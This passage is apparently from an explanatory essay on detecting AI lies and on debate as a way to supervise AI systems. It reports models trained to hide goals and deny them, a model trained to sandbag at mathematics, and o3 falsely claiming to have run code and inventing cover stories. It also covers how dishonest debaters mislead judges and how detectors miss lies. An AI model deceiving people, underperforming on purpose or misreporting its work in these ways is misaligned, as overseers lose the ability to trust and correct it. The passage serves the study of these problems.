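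Instructed lies may also be a poor guide to dishonesty in real products. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues instead studied Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. The researchers selected 90 questions that one of these models answered especially inaccurately. For the ground truth, they extracted more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, and had another model verify them.

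They then asked the censored models to check their own answers in two ways. In classification, they presented the answer to the model as another model's work. In confession, they asked the model in a follow-up question whether its last response contained anything inaccurate or biased. Classification was nearly as accurate as GPT-4.1 mini judging the same answers, which the researchers treat as an upper bound. Confession worked on the larger model, Qwen3-32B, though with more false alarms. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

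A model may recognise a falsehood and still fail to admit that it told one, possibly because censorship training mainly affects what it says when it speaks as the assistant. A user can therefore check an answer by pasting it into a new conversation and presenting it as someone else's. Casademunt and colleagues' test was somewhat easier than real use, because it left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, and a checker can't skip the doubtful cases.

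Getting the truth out of the models was harder than detecting falsehoods. When the researchers pooled ten answers to each question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts. After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, they included 73%. Adding 16 truthful answers to other questions to the conversation also helped, perhaps because the censorship weakens in long conversations. No technique removed all the false answers.

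Casademunt and colleagues suggest that lie detection may be surprisingly easy. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) are much less optimistic in *Did you lie?*. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, they studied models that lie about their own hidden behaviour. This is a harder case because a censored model can compare its answer with plenty of public history, but nothing published describes what a particular model is hiding.

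Before testing any detector, Cooney and colleagues had to establish that the models were lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it automatically. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted their false statements. They therefore trained 13 models that write out private reasoning before they reply, and kept only the lies where this reasoning showed the hidden belief.

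Researchers trained a model to believe that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, it denied having this information. But when a user asked it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine form of "pleased". An examiner who suspected the secret could catch the model this way without reading its private reasoning. Across a range of indirect tasks like this, models assumed the gender they were trained on in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the underlying model, though sometimes only in their private reasoning. Suspecting the right secret is the hard part, since a translation exercise doesn't show whether the model also invents citations.

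Cooney and colleagues also compared automated detectors. One used Pacchiardi and colleagues' approach, based on the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 unrelated questions. Two others were probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The Apollo probe reads them while the model makes its statement. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them afterward, when the model answers yes or no to a question about whether it lied, and ignores which answer the model gives. The table shows the median balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 0.50.

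| Detector | Reads | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Answer probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Apollo probe | Activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The unrelated questions performed near chance against trained lies. Training was probably not the only cause, because they also performed near chance when the researchers prompted the model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85 in the prompted test, so its decline does seem to come from training. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee success either.

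A fourth detector, a judge model that reads the private reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies. This score overstates the detector's value because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but may be useful alongside other evidence. They did not train any model to evade the detectors, and such training could make lies even harder to detect.

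### When the same denial can be true or false

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of falsehood that a model tells against its own belief. The transcript is enough to show that a contextual falsehood is a lie, as when a program reports an error and the model then tells the user that everything worked. An introspective falsehood can't be identified from the transcript alone, since a model with a hidden goal can deny having one in the same words that a model without one would use honestly.

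When two denials read the same but only one is true, a judge who sees only the transcript has to give both the same verdict, and will be wrong about one of them. To tell them apart, the judge needs to know something about the model itself.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 160,000 transcripts, nearly all containing contextual falsehoods or their honest counterparts. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The researchers asked each model about goals it had and goals it didn't, and removed its private reasoning from the transcripts. They scored each probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest denial. One probe had a median score of 90.8% across the eight models. Cooney and colleagues' best probes reached 75% on the same measure, although the tests were not identical.

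Simple questioning did just as well. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a further denial. This method had a median score of 91.3%. A model can answer "yes, I was truthful" after both a true statement and a lie, but still give the admission a higher probability after the lie. Chat users see the answer but not the probabilities, so this method is mostly available to developers and to researchers who can run the model themselves.

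The results for individual models show that a test of belief can be fragile. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with customers on the free service. The researchers' probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the model's denials when free customers asked about the hidden goal.

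The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free customers, and that this persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. The denial still gives the free customer a false belief about the system, so it is misleading even if there is no lie to detect. An auditor who questioned the model as a free customer could clear a product that misleads everyone else.

The probe also scored only 63% on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when they asked. Any detector's misses could be explained that way, so the explanation needs independent support. They provide some evidence for it, as the score rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. It may therefore work better to show a system evidence of its own behaviour before asking about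 it.

### A speaker with no record of its reasons

Some false statements about a system's own actions may involve neither a mistaken belief about the world nor a secret. In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. It describes more than 1,000 conversations with a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, some with human testers and some with AI agents built to look for unusual behaviour.

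In these tests, o3 had no tool for running code, but it repeatedly claimed to have run some. It even claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave a number that it claimed to have tested with a program. When the user objected that the number was not prime, o3 blamed an error in copying the result instead of admitting that it had never run a program.

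Each challenge therefore produced new false claims, which were harder to check than the original one. A user can test whether a number is prime but has no way to look up whether a non-existent laptop had a copying problem. The testers could tell that o3's claims were false because they knew which tools it had. They were looking for this behaviour, so the number of conversations is weak evidence of how often it happened in ordinary use. Still, the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected in 2025 and 2026 show other systems inventing work in a similar way.

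Transluce offered several possible explanations, including the loss of the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models wrote private reasoning before each reply, and the software discarded it before the next turn. When a user asked o3 how it had reached an answer, the model therefore had only the visible conversation to go on. It could say that it did not know, or it could write an account that fitted its earlier replies. A human programmer who had written the same message might well have run the code on a laptop, so a model trained on human writing could produce such an account without intending to deceive.

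On this reading, asking o3 for its reasons is like asking someone to explain a note in their own handwriting that they don't remember writing. The explanation may be right, but it is based on the note rather than memory. Claiming to have run code is still a negligent falsehood if the system could have recognised that it had no way to do so.

Some questions about a model's reasoning are still useful after the reasoning is lost. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, and treated that answer as its belief. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer, removed the reasoning, and asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" For every Qwen model except the smallest, answer probabilities separated honest from pressured answers almost perfectly. This probably worked because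 a model can solve the question again and compare the result with its stated answer. It has no similar way to work out whether it ran a program an hour ago. Checking that requires a log, and a checker with a reliable log has little need to question the model.

### Asking what an outsider would think

Most of these methods look for falsehoods, so they miss selective truths. Evans and colleagues propose exposing these with a type of follow-up question they call truthfulness amplification. The user asks the system, "Would a knowledgeable third party think that you have been misleading in this conversation?" Another version asks whether the user would change their mind significantly after a day of independent research.

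When an assistant has left something out, these questions ask it for an answer that can be true or false. For example, the earlier reply about the town's water left out that undercooked chicken had made the pupils ill. If the user asks whether a day of research would change their mind, the answer "no" would be false, and an assistant with the health inspectors' findings could recognise that. If it answers "yes", the user knows to keep asking.

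The wording matters because questions about a system's motives are hard to check. Evans and colleagues give the example "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" Nobody can currently verify the answer except through indirect evidence. A prediction about what an outsider would conclude is easier to test, because somebody can ask the outsider. Evans and colleagues imagine an independent firm of "AI Auditors" with a public record of past rulings. A user could then ask the system whether the auditors would consider the last few minutes of conversation misleading. With enough past rulings, the question would have one clearly truthful answer.

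Casademunt and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for this approach, since their censored models were better at judging an answer as outsiders than as its author. But their prompt hid who had written the answer, and Evans and colleagues' question does not. The experiment also tested factual accuracy more directly than whether the whole answer left a false impression.

Evans and colleagues also suggest asking several related questions to catch honest mistakes. This works best if the errors are at least partly independent. If a system had a 20% chance of getting each of three questions wrong, and the errors were fully independent, it would get all three wrong only 0.8% of the time. This figure can be far too low when errors share a cause. For example, one misconception produced both wrong answers from the model that described a cube as an octahedron. Asking that model what a third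 party would say would not help either, because it would predict that any knowledgeable person would agree with it.

Questioning a system that lies consistently does not force an admission. Evans and colleagues' proposal depends on systems that answer follow-up questions willingly, seldom state negligent falsehoods and never tell a deliberate falsehood to cover an earlier one. Models trained to deny their hidden behaviour fail the last condition by design. The question can still be worth asking, because a flat "no" gives an adjudicator a clear statement to assess later, which the original omission did not. A debate opponent can press for the same kind of answer. A developer who rewards the right answer in training may only teach the system to give that answer.

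When a system has no record of its reasons, the third-party question is more useful than asking why it said something, because the system can answer by rereading the conversation and comparing it with its own knowledge. This could reveal that a summary left out the strongest counterargument. But it would not have exposed the coding agent's unsaved files, since nothing in that conversation showed that the files were missing.

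## How a debate before a judge works

A questioner who doesn't know what an AI system has left out may never ask the question that would reveal it. In a debate, a second AI system looks for such omissions. It knows about as much as the first and wins if the first loses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers they can't check themselves.

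In the basic version, two AI systems receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because a debater that changes its answer loses. If both play well, they follow the one line of argument that decides the choice, rather than listing everything relevant to it.

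A debater can win by refuting a single point, even if its opponent has made several. This keeps debates short, but it works badly when a good case rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated its confidence. A debater can also argue that nobody can answer the question with confidence. Without that option, a confident answer would win even when the question was too hard for both debaters.

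Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly for training. Two copies of a model would debate many questions, and the winner of each debate would be rewarded. After training, a user could take the model's answer without holding a debate. A checker can also hold a debate about a single statement without any training, but the theory assumes that the debaters argue well, and in that case they may not.

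### Why a lie should be harder to defend

The proposal depends on the assumption that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

In an informal test of debate with human players, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. Each debater can reveal only one pixel. Bob falsely claims that the animal is a dog. When Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle she has drawn there. Bob then needs a new lie that explains this and fits the rest of the picture. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it to the judge.

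This works because Alice can find the flaw in Bob's story. If Bob were a much stronger debater than Alice, he might tell lies she could not refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same model. Even an equally strong debater may not be able to refute a lie if doing so takes an enormous amount of work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the 2018 theory assumed that an honest debater could simulate an exponential number of computing steps.

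The judge also has to be able to settle the last disputed point. A debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Further argument should not keep changing the verdict, and revealed evidence must be genuine. Each debater must gain from exposing the other. If a developer rewarded both for appearing honest, the debaters could tell the same consistent lie.

Decades earlier, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined a similar argument in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the information is verifiable, so the parties can withhold facts but not invent them.

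A decision-maker who understands the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition between them. For example, a shrewd car buyer knows that a dealer would mention low mileage, and takes silence about it as bad news. A naive buyer doesn't notice the silence. A second dealer selling the same model may not help this buyer, because both dealers gain from hiding its faulty brakes, but a dealer selling a rival model would mention them. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the decision-maker's need for knowledge and sophistication. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

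Debaters have opposed interests because one side's win is the other's loss, but this applies only to the verdict. Two debaters defending different wrong answers have no reason to mention that both are wrong. The economic result also applies more to information gaps than to capability gaps, because it concerns only which facts are revealed.

### Narrowing a false total to one entry

Debate can help with long reasoning by reducing it to one small step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about the number of primes below some large number. The same procedure works on ordinary accounts.

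Suppose a charity's accounts list 1,024 payments that add up to £61,440, but an AI system reports a total of £61,540. The judge has time to look up only one payment. An opponent disputes the total, so the system must give a subtotal for each half of the list. It gives £30,720 for the first 512 payments and £30,820 for the rest. The judge confirms that these add up to £61,540. Since that total is false, at least one subtotal must be false. The opponent has added up the whole list and picks the second half.

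The system then has to split those 512 payments into two groups of 256 and give a subtotal for each, and the opponent again picks a false one. After ten rounds, a single payment is left, and the system has to claim, say, that payment 700 was £160. The judge looks it up and finds that it was £60.

The judge has done ten additions and looked up one payment, instead of adding up the whole list. A list of about a million payments would take twenty rounds. A system that reported the true total could defend it by giving true subtotals in every round, because any payment the opponent ended up with would match the records.

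The procedure fails if the system can change its subtotals after the opponent picks a half. Suppose the opponent picks the second half, and the system then says it made a mistake and the extra £100 belongs in the first half. The second half now has its true subtotal, £30,720, so the system can tell the truth for the rest of the debate. The last payment matches the records, and the judge accepts a false total. The system must therefore commit to both subtotals before the opponent chooses, so that it can't move the error out of the chosen half.

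Irving and colleagues tested how much a liar gains from being able to change its story, using a game with images of handwritten digits. An honest program and a lying one both saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest program won 88.9% of the games with six revealed pixels. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so that it could change its lie during the game, the honest program won 74.4%. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%.

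### The tricks of human debaters

It is much harder for a judge to hold a debater to an argument in words than to a number, which the judge can write down. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, found this in trials at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. People played the debaters, with one defending the correct answer to a physics puzzle and the other a clearly worse one. A typical puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

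Judges were supposed to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour. The honest debater often could not keep the judge's attention on the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

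Barnes and colleagues made each round depend on a single disputed claim. Both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and object to parts of the other's argument. Each then has to concede or challenge every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the debater's own argument, so the debater can't ignore it. If the debater challenges an objection, the next round can be about that objection alone. The winner of the last round wins the debate, which stops a debater from retreating to a more persuasive part of its case. When there were several challenged objections, the researchers made the test harder by letting the dishonest debater choose which one to debate next.

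In another trick, a dishonest debater broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true, much like the reply about the town's water supply. An honest debater who only attacked this argument seemed to do worse than one who also presented a case. Under the new rules, each side presents its own argument and attacks the other's, and both write at the same time so that neither can frame the question first.

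The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest. If both accept a claim, the judge can treat it as true. A debater caught lying loses. This is simpler than weighing two long arguments, but the assumption can be false. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter in theory as long as complete honesty beats every dishonest strategy. They worry more about training, where a system may get no reward for becoming slightly less dishonest.

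### Questioning an earlier copy of a debater

The rules limit each argument to 250 characters, which helps the judge but leaves little room to define terms. Dishonest debaters exploited this. In one debate, a player argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

The argument depends on whether "the iceberg" includes the air inside it. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it includes the air, its displacement doesn't change. The player could say that "the iceberg" included the air when the opponent challenged the spill, and that it meant only the ice when the opponent challenged the increase in displacement. This is the same move as changing a subtotal in the accounts, except that the words stay the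 same, so the judge can't easily see what has changed.

The honest debater could ask for a definition during the debate, but by then the dishonest debater may know which part of the argument is under attack. Barnes and colleagues therefore let a debater question a copy of its opponent from just after the opponent wrote the claim. The copy hasn't seen any later objections, so it can't choose the definition that best answers them.

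In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy what the displacement refers to. If the answer is only the ice, the honest debater would attack the step from displacement to spilling. If the answer includes the air, it would attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the opponent later uses a different definition, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. A refusal to answer also helps, because a debater that won't say whether it accepts a claim should not be able to rely on that claim later.

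In a smaller example, there are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater claims that there are five and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If this range excludes 5, the second claim is false, because only 7 is left. If it includes 5, the second claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice, once in this range and once among the primes up to 5. Either definition exposes a flaw, and an earlier copy of the debater has to choose one before it knows what the opponent will attack.

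The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge doesn't have to read all of it. Each question or answer can be up to 200 characters long, and a debater can quote the exchanges that help its case.

Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues needed substitutes for copying. One substitute allows a debater who gets an unexpected answer to return to the earlier round, have the opponent commit to an answer, and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back.

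They also proposed a version with teams of two, but had not tested it. One member of each team leaves the room. If a debater seems to have changed a definition, the absent teammate returns, reads only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question. The challenger's teammate then sees both answers and guesses which came from the person who had been outside. A correct guess wins the debate, because it suggests that the later part of the debate changed the answer.

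Cross-examination can be unfair to an honest debater too. The rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If an honest debater gives a careless answer one time in ten, its opponent has about a 65% chance of getting at least one to quote in ten independent attempts. The judge would have to see all ten answers to tell whether the honest debater had made a slip or changed its story.

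Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no debater would gain by changing its own. A debater gains by being consistent with its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, even though the opponent may be another copy of the same model. They found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, which is much weaker evidence than a measured rise in accuracy. Cross-examination does little against an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither the opponent nor the judge can locate.

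A debater that keeps its definitions fixed can still choose which true claims to make and in what order. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a later mathematical version of debate, in which the debaters still query independent copies of each other. They show that a debater can slant its reports slightly to convey information about an unrelated question without losing the debate. The judge may therefore reach the correct verdict but get a biased impression of something else. An opponent rewarded only for the verdict has little reason to correct that impression.

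### Who chooses the answer

Later experiments mostly use language models as debaters, and the experiments differ in who chooses the answers. The table also includes consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer without an opponent.

| Format | Who chooses the answer | Who argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Each debater | The other debater, if its answer differs |
| Assigned debate | The researchers | A debater that must defend the other answer |
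| Open debate | One debater | A debater that must defend the other answer |
| Proposer and critic | The proposer | The critic, if it disagrees |
| Assigned consultancy | The researchers | Nobody |
| Open consultancy | The consultant | Nobody |

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used both assigned and open debate. In assigned debate, one side defends the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. This makes scoring easy, but it departs from the original proposal, in which both debaters could give the same answer and nobody had to lie. It also ensures that one of the two answers is right, an assurance that a person with a single chatbot reply doesn't have.

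In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have given if asked directly, and the other has to argue against that answer even if it is right. This setup tests whether an opponent can correct a sincere mistake.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The critic does not have to invent an objection to a sound answer, so its agreement can be informative. This format is the closest to checking a statement from a system in use, because the judge has one statement to accept or reject.

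In this format the critic and the proposer can both win, so their interests are no longer necessarily opposed. This is a drawback because a critic trained on the verdicts might learn to agree with whatever the judge is likely to accept. Elasky and colleagues did not test the effect of training. They found that most of the benefit came from a single critique and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference to the verdicts.

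The order of turns can also affect the result. In the four-pixel digit game without a fixed lie, the honest program won 68.4% of the games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. Irving and colleagues suggest having both sides move simultaneously or holding two debates with the order reversed. Simultaneous turns remove the advantage of moving last, but a debater then can't answer a new point until the next round. Elasky and colleagues let the critic read the solution first and then have both sides write their speeches simultaneously.

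Quotations need a separate safeguard when the judge can't see the source. In some of the tests by Kenton and colleagues, only the debaters had the article that answered the question, and a tool checked whether each quoted passage appeared in it. This check catches invented quotations and brings the debate closer to Milgrom and Roberts's assumption that information can be verified. It doesn't catch genuine quotations taken out of context, so the opponent has to find and quote the rest of the passage.

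### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

To test whether an opponent helps, researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer without an opponent. In the assigned version, the system defends the correct answer half the time and an incorrect one the other half, and the judge can ask it questions. Kenton and colleagues chose this split to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback, in which people can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

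Debate can look better than it is when compared with assigned consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that researchers choose, correct half the time. Suppose the model would choose the correct answer to 90% of questions, and the judge believes whatever it argues. The judge will be right 90% of the time if the model chooses its answers, but only 50% of the time if researchers assign them. A debate that makes the judge right 75% of the time beats assigned consultancy by 25 percentage points, but is 15 points worse than letting the model choose. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

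Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that letting a system choose its own answer can work even if the system might be deceptive, provided that training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy as their main comparison. The proposer defends its own solution in both conditions, so the main difference is whether there is a critic.

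Open consultancy can hide a different problem. Kenton and colleagues found that, in this setup, consultants who had chosen the wrong answer convinced judges as often as those who had chosen the right one. A good average score may then reflect only how often the consultant is right, and the judge offers no protection when the consultant is wrong. Assigned consultancy exposes this weakness, because a judge who believes everything scores 50%. For a checker, the best comparison reports results separately for answers the consultant got right and those it got wrong.

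Kenton and colleagues also had the judge answer the questions without help. This comparison matters because a one-sided argument can leave a judge less accurate than no argument. If the judge does better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than without help, the opponent may only have offset the harm a one-sided argument does.

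## When debate helps a judge who knows less or reasons less well

Researchers can create an information gap by giving a text to the debaters but not the judge. Many early tests of debate used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The questions are hard for anyone who hasn't read the passage closely, and each has a known correct answer.

### Debates about a passage the judge hasn't read

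In the first experiments, debate did not help judges who knew less. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a passage write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who had not read the whole passage, then chose between the two answers. Short extracts from the passage made them more accurate, but the arguments did not. A follow-up, *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, added a round of counterarguments, and judges were still about as accurate with the arguments as without them.

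*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had more success with people as both debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single speaker defended a wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the consultancy errors to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, so the gain seems to have depended on the debaters' skill. The judges also began without strong opinions, so the study does not show how debate affects people or models with prior beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examines that question.

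A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* that language models could also be useful debaters. Models that could read the passage debated before judges who could not. Language-model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate and 48% without help, while human judges answered 88% and 60% correctly. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as one would expect if true answers are easier to defend.

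Debate may have helped the judges mainly by showing them the right part of the text, rather than by exposing falsehoods. Suppose the hidden passage is a story, and the question is why a woman sells her boat. A consultant assigned the answer "she needed the money" quotes a scene in which she worries about a bill, but omits a later scene in which a doctor tells her that she is losing her sight. An opponent would quote that later scene, and the judge could pick the right answer from the quotation alone, without finding any flaw in the consultant's argument.

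Several results fit this explanation. In Parrish and colleagues' tests, extracts helped judges but arguments did not. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks in tests where the judge can see the passage. In Kenton and colleagues' tests with hidden articles, every judge, including one too weak to benefit from the debates, did best when it was simply given the article.

Finding the right evidence is still useful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's reply is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. That person may not know which document to ask for. An opponent with access to the same documents can find the passage that matters. But if the judge already has that passage, or could easily get it, these experiments give little reason to expect a debate to add much.

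### Judges that can see all the evidence

To study the capability gap separately, Kenton and colleagues compared questions about an article hidden from the judge with questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The second group covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images. The study used 128 questions from each of nine tasks across the two groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and four models of different strengths judged. These models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, so the pattern of results is more informative than the scores.

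Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but assigned consultancy is a weak baseline. The next table compares how judges did on the text questions with a debate and with no help.

| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

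Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap. Of the two judges between them in ability, only GPT-3.5 showed a statistically significant gain. Its p-value was 0.037, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur about 4% of the time if debate had no effect. Because several judges were tested, a single result at that level is weak evidence. On the image questions, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge, debate made no clear difference either.

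Debate could do better or worse than this. Developers usually train models to answer questions directly, so they may be unfamiliar with judging debates, and Kenton and colleagues suggest training judges for the task. But the developers had also trained these models to be honest, which may have hampered the debaters that had to defend wrong answers. Debaters that lied more readily might have misled the judges more often.

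Every debater was more persuasive when defending the right answer, which supports the assumption that lies are harder to defend. Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grows as debaters become more skilled. Kenton and colleagues found no clear trend of this kind, and stronger debaters in their study made the judges only slightly more accurate.

When the debater could choose its own answer, debate made the judge more sceptical than consultancy did. Misses fell sharply, but false alarms rose.

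This trade can lower overall accuracy when most answers are right. On the hidden-article questions, the debater chose correctly 88% of the time, so each percentage point of accuracy lost on right answers cancels about seven points gained on wrong ones. Judges were more accurate overall on those questions after open consultancy. On the image questions, where the debater was right 71% of the time, a gain of about 2.5 points on wrong answers would offset each point lost on right ones. A checker who mainly wants to catch wrong answers might accept the trade in both cases.

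### Critics on code and logic puzzles

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues found larger gains with a critic that could agree with the proposer instead of having to oppose it. In each test, a stronger model was both the proposer and the critic, and a weaker model was the judge. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so no evidence was hidden from it.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and uses it to produce a new grid. Test programs or stored answers provided the ground truth. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how many points higher the judge's macro-F1 (multiplied by 100) was after a debate than after open consultancy.

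| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

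The gains in the second and third rows are too small to distinguish from zero, although the experiment could have missed real gains of less than about three to five points. A judge evidently doesn't need to be good at solving a problem to benefit from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, but gained as much as the larger Qwen judge, which solved almost two-thirds of its problems. Checking whether a rule fits some grids is often easier than finding the rule.

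Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong programs. Elasky and colleagues' published scores for the larger Qwen pairing imply that the judge accepted about 62% of wrong programs after a consultancy and about 33% after a debate with a critic. It accepted about 95% of correct programs in both cases.

Even so, a judge with these rates would be unreliable where misleading statements are rare. If 200 of 10,000 statements were misleading, the judge would catch about 134 after a debate and 77 after a consultancy. After a debate, it would also wrongly reject about 450 sound statements, so fewer than one in four of the statements it rejected would be misleading.

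The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions included treating the proposer's defence as biased and working through an example before deciding. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and two related instructions, the Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 after a consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.847 after a debate. This cut debate's gain over consultancy to 7.3 points, which they treat as the more robust estimate. They did not repeat the logic puzzles with the simpler instructions, so those gains could also be too large.

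Adding a second consultant did not help the judge as adding a critic did. With the larger Qwen pairing, another model that solved the problem and defended its own solution made no clear difference, and with the smaller pairing it lowered the judge's score. The benefit of debate on code therefore does not seem to come only from using more computing power.

The critic helps a better judge less. Qwen3.5-122B, judging the same code transcripts with the original instructions, scored 0.805 after a consultancy and 0.837 after a debate. The smaller judge scored almost the same after a debate, 0.833. The critic may have brought the weak judge up to roughly the level of a strong one, but been unable to take either much further.

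### A better critic and a judge that checks

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verifies the critic's objections instead of taking them on trust.

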